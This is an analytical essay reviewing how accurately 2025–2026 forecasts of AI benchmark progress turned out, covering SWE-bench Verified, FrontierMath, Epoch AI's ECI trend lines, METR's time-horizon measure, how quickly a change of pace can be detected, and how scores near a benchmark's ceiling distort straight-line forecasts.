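Since early 2025, forecasts of the best AI scores have been both too high and too low, but most of the large errors were underestimates. Extending a straight line through record-setting models has given accurate forecasts while the pace of progress stayed the same. The worst errors occurred when the pace changed or when benchmark scores were close to 0% or 100%.

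### Too high on SWE-bench Verified

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast that the best public systems would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified in January 2026. In February 2026, the top score on the public leaderboard, which Xu and colleagues later analysed, was 79.2%. The leaderboard is the right comparison because Pimpale and colleagues took the high scores for their forecast from it.

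The forecast was about 8 points too high. A forecast of no change from April 2025, when the best score was about 64%, would have missed by more. The forecast rises from 87% in January 2026 to 90% in March. If it had risen at the same pace in log-odds before January, it would have passed the leaderboard's 79.2% around September 2025, so the leaderboard was four or five months behind the forecast.

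Pimpale and colleagues gave a range for the date when the best systems would reach 90%, but not for the January score. Their central date was March 2026, which would have required almost 11 more points in about a month. Their 95% range runs to September 2027, so the February score doesn't contradict their forecast.

The forecasters had warned that their forecast might be too low because they fitted it mostly to models from before the reasoning era. Reasoning models did speed up progress, yet the forecast was too high, so the causes are more likely statistical. The fitted curve levels off at 100%, but some tasks may be impossible to pass as written or may not run properly. OpenAI, for instance, left out 23 of the 500 tasks when it tested o3. If a tenth of the tasks were unsolvable, rescaling the curve to level off at 90% would lower a forecast of 87% to 78%. The forecast also combined results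 from simple tools and elaborate scaffolds, so better scaffolds could have looked like better models.

*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in April 2025, made a similar error. In the scenario, the best score reaches 85% by the end of August 2025. Aaron Staley put the actual figure at 75% in a comment on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

Pimpale and colleagues' other forecasts for January 2026 are harder to score. They expected 54% on SWE-bench Verified for models with simple tools, 66% on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench for the best systems, and 0.73 on RE-Bench, where 1 matches human experts. A fair test needs results from that month with the same kind of tools and the same number of attempts. Their range for when models will match experts on RE-Bench would be hard to contradict anyway, because it runs from August 2025 to May 2033.

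### Too low on mathematics

Human forecasters, by contrast, mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own for LEAP, a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025.

| Forecaster and measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, FrontierMath | 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
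| Todd, LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters, length of task that models complete 80% of the time | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Todd, the same measure | 6 hours | On track in October 2026 |
| Superforecasters, combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were well above most other people's but still far too low. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

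AI seems to have progressed faster in mathematics than most forecasters expected. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027.

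He blames two mistakes for many of his low forecasts. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. That error came from a change in how developers build models. He also made a statistical mistake by treating a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step. In log-odds, that rise is 0.71, close to the 0.81 for a rise from 10% to 20% and much larger than the 0.20 for a rise from 10% to 12%.

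### Epoch's line after September 2026

Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models used data from 1 September 2026, when the best ECI score was 162.5. Lee has since reported a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra. The line reaches 166 in late September, and its 90% prediction interval includes 166 from September to late December. For any release date between 1 September and 5 December, the line would have missed by at most about 3 points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 3.5.

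This result is encouraging, but it is a weak test because it involves one model, the interval is 9 or 10 points wide, and Epoch may have rescaled older scores slightly when it added new ones. The line missed by just over 1 point in each of the two previous half-years, which is better evidence, although those forecasts were reconstructed afterwards.

### What a change of pace does to a forecast

The ECI frontier rose by about 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 points a year for reasoning models. Extending Epoch's non-reasoning trend line to 9 June 2026 gives 143.7, almost 19 points below the score of Claude Fable 5, which came out that day. About a quarter of the gap comes from a jump when reasoning models arrived, and the rest from the steeper trend that followed.

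The next table shows how quickly a forecaster could have adjusted. Each forecast is for 11 December 2025, when GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1. The forecasts are new calculations from Epoch's September 2026 scores. Each uses only models that had set records by the date a forecaster would have made it, starting with GPT-4.

| Date of forecast | Line through all record-setters | Line through reasoning models only |
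|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 132.1 | No models yet |
| End of 2024 | 145.0 | 165.2 |
| End of June 2025 | 151.6 | 155.5 |

At the end of 2024, both lines missed by 10 points, the first too low and the second too high. The first still gave too much weight to the slow period. The second relied on two models, o1-mini and o1, whose scores were unusually far apart. The average of the two lines would have been almost exactly right, but only by luck. Six months later, three more record-setting models had brought the second line to within half a point.

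A change of pace affects the other methods differently. A forecast based on the mean, spread and number of models misses the first jump and may then predict that it will happen again. This partly explains why the method was 8.9 points too high for the second half of 2025. Erdil and Sevilla's method predicts that improvements on a benchmark will shrink, so a run of larger ones would make its forecasts too low. In a two-step forecast, a change of pace makes the prediction of general capability less accurate, but the conversion from capability to a benchmark score can remain accurate.

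Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves, published in April 2026, found acceleration on three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. For the ECI, the tests on unseen results started from a June 2024 cut-off. Epoch decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their six-month error. It also checked whether removing single observations or blocks of daily data changed which curve performed best. Several accelerating curves performed nearly as well as the best one, so the test supports a speed-up but can't show what shape it will take.

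The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models have only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect. The other three measures consist mainly of mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in both fields automatically, so both are well suited to reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding correct answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

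### How soon a forecaster would notice

If the ECI had existed in 2024, it would have shown the jump from reasoning models immediately. A line through the five record-setters from March 2023 to June 2024 predicts a score of 129.2 for 12 September 2024, with a 90% prediction interval of about ±3.6 points. OpenAI's o1-mini, released that day, scored 136.6. In December, o1 scored almost 13 points above the same line, which suggests that the trend had steepened as well as jumped.

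A change in pace alone takes longer to detect than a jump. If the pace had doubled from 14 to 28 points a year right after Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, a typical new record would have fallen outside Epoch's 90% interval after about five months. If the pace had risen by only half, to 21 points a year, this would have taken about 13 months, assuming the interval kept widening at the same rate.

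Forecasters can also count how many records in a row are above the line. If the line is right, each record has roughly an even chance of being above it, so five in a row would happen about 3% of the time. Reasoning models have set a record every 53 days on average, so five would take almost nine months. The last three of Epoch's 13 record-setters are above its line, which would happen by luck about one time in eight.

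Faster warnings bring more false alarms, as Ho and colleagues found with their simulated test.

### Choosing the date of the change

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI fitted two joined lines to 17 record-setting models. It tried 5,000 dates for the point where the lines meet and kept the one with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. The slope rose from 8.3 points per year before that date to 15.5 after it.

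The winning date is the best-fitting of 5,000 candidates, so its fit is partly luck. Epoch's published measures of fit imply that the two lines had about 42% less squared error than a single line. If the pace had not changed, adding a bend at a date fixed in advance would still have removed about 7% of the squared error on average, and searching for the best date would have removed more. The 42% reduction is large enough to make a real change likely, but the date of that change is less certain than the fit implies.

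When Epoch refitted the lines to random resamples of the data, the 90% range for the date when the slope changed ran from March 2023 to August 2024. The later slope was 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one. The two-line model beat the single line in 80% to 90% of resamples, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra complexity.

The range ends just before the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. One likely explanation is that the two lines had to meet. Lines that meet can't show a sudden jump, so the best fit to a jump starts the steeper line early. Epoch's later, separate lines for reasoning and other models are 4.7 points apart on the day o1-mini came out.

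The same problem affects the evidence for a newer speed-up at Anthropic. METR concluded that the company's scores had risen about twice as fast since October 2025. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart with different lines and groups of models. A jump at Claude Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits well. Both versions include faster progress, but their forecasts differ because a jump need not happen again.

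### METR's time horizon

METR's original paper (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and others, 2025) found that the time horizon at a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth later sped up, with the horizon doubling about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025, according to *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025). Even so, Greenblatt had thought that models might reach 8 hours by August 2025, when GPT-5 reached only 2 hours and 17 minutes.

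A year-ahead forecast depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours in November 2025. By the end of 2026, the best model's time horizon would reach about 18 hours if it doubled every seven months, or about 49 hours if it doubled every four. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too low and expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

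METR updated its time-horizon measure on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title also says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That article attributes a doubling time of four months to the original plot, but the 2025 paper gave seven.

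The ECI supports a doubling time close to four months. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of the time horizon. At 14.2 points a year, the time horizon would double every 4.2 months. This agreement isn't fully independent evidence, because both measures rely heavily on tasks whose answers computers can check.

Models did much worse on tasks that needed judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecast of the time horizon on software tasks can therefore be accurate and still mislead someone planning to use AI for open-ended research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from ECI scores with data on work inside two AI companies. At an 80%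 success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizon. METR estimates how long each task takes people, often from very few attempts. For its January 2026 version, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in these times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if these times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people's times typically differ, every time horizon could be 2.3 times too long or too short.

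Multiplying every time horizon by 2.3 moves the trend up without changing its slope on a logarithmic scale. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so models would reach any given level almost five months earlier if the time horizon doubles every four months. The estimated doubling time would be wrong if the people METR timed on harder tasks were more skilled than those it timed on easier ones, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

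Doublings of the time horizon may not be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Frontier models went from about 5 minutes in March 2023 to about 30 in October 2024, so this difference probably made progress in that period look faster than it was. It can't explain the faster doubling in 2025, when the best models were already past 30 minutes.

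### When a benchmark nears its ceiling

METR's original tasks also became too easy. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. With so few failures left, METR couldn't tell how long a task would have to be before the model usually failed, and the 95% range for the model's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Understanding AI pointed out that the apparent speed-up in early 2026 could therefore have been real or a statistical artefact. METR's new, longer tasks address this problem but are expensive to create and difficult to time.

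The apparent slowdown near 100% can make a straight-line forecast badly wrong. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, if models gain 14.2 ECI points a year, going from 50% to 53% takes about two weeks, while 95% to 98% takes almost four months. Near the middle, the score rises at about 75 points a year. A forecaster who extended that pace from 80% would predict 99% three months later, but the S-shaped curve gives 89%.

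Using an S-shaped curve prevents this error only if the curve has the right ceiling, which is hard to estimate from scores in the middle of the range. If 5% of the tasks are faulty, the best models' scores will level off at about 95% however capable the models become. A curve with a ceiling of 100% will then keep predicting gains that the benchmark can't record.

FrontierMath has gone from being too hard for models to being nearly solved in about a year. Todd expected a score of 97% in 2030, and models reached 94% in September 2026. Even if models become far better at mathematics by 2030, the score can rise by only 6 more points.
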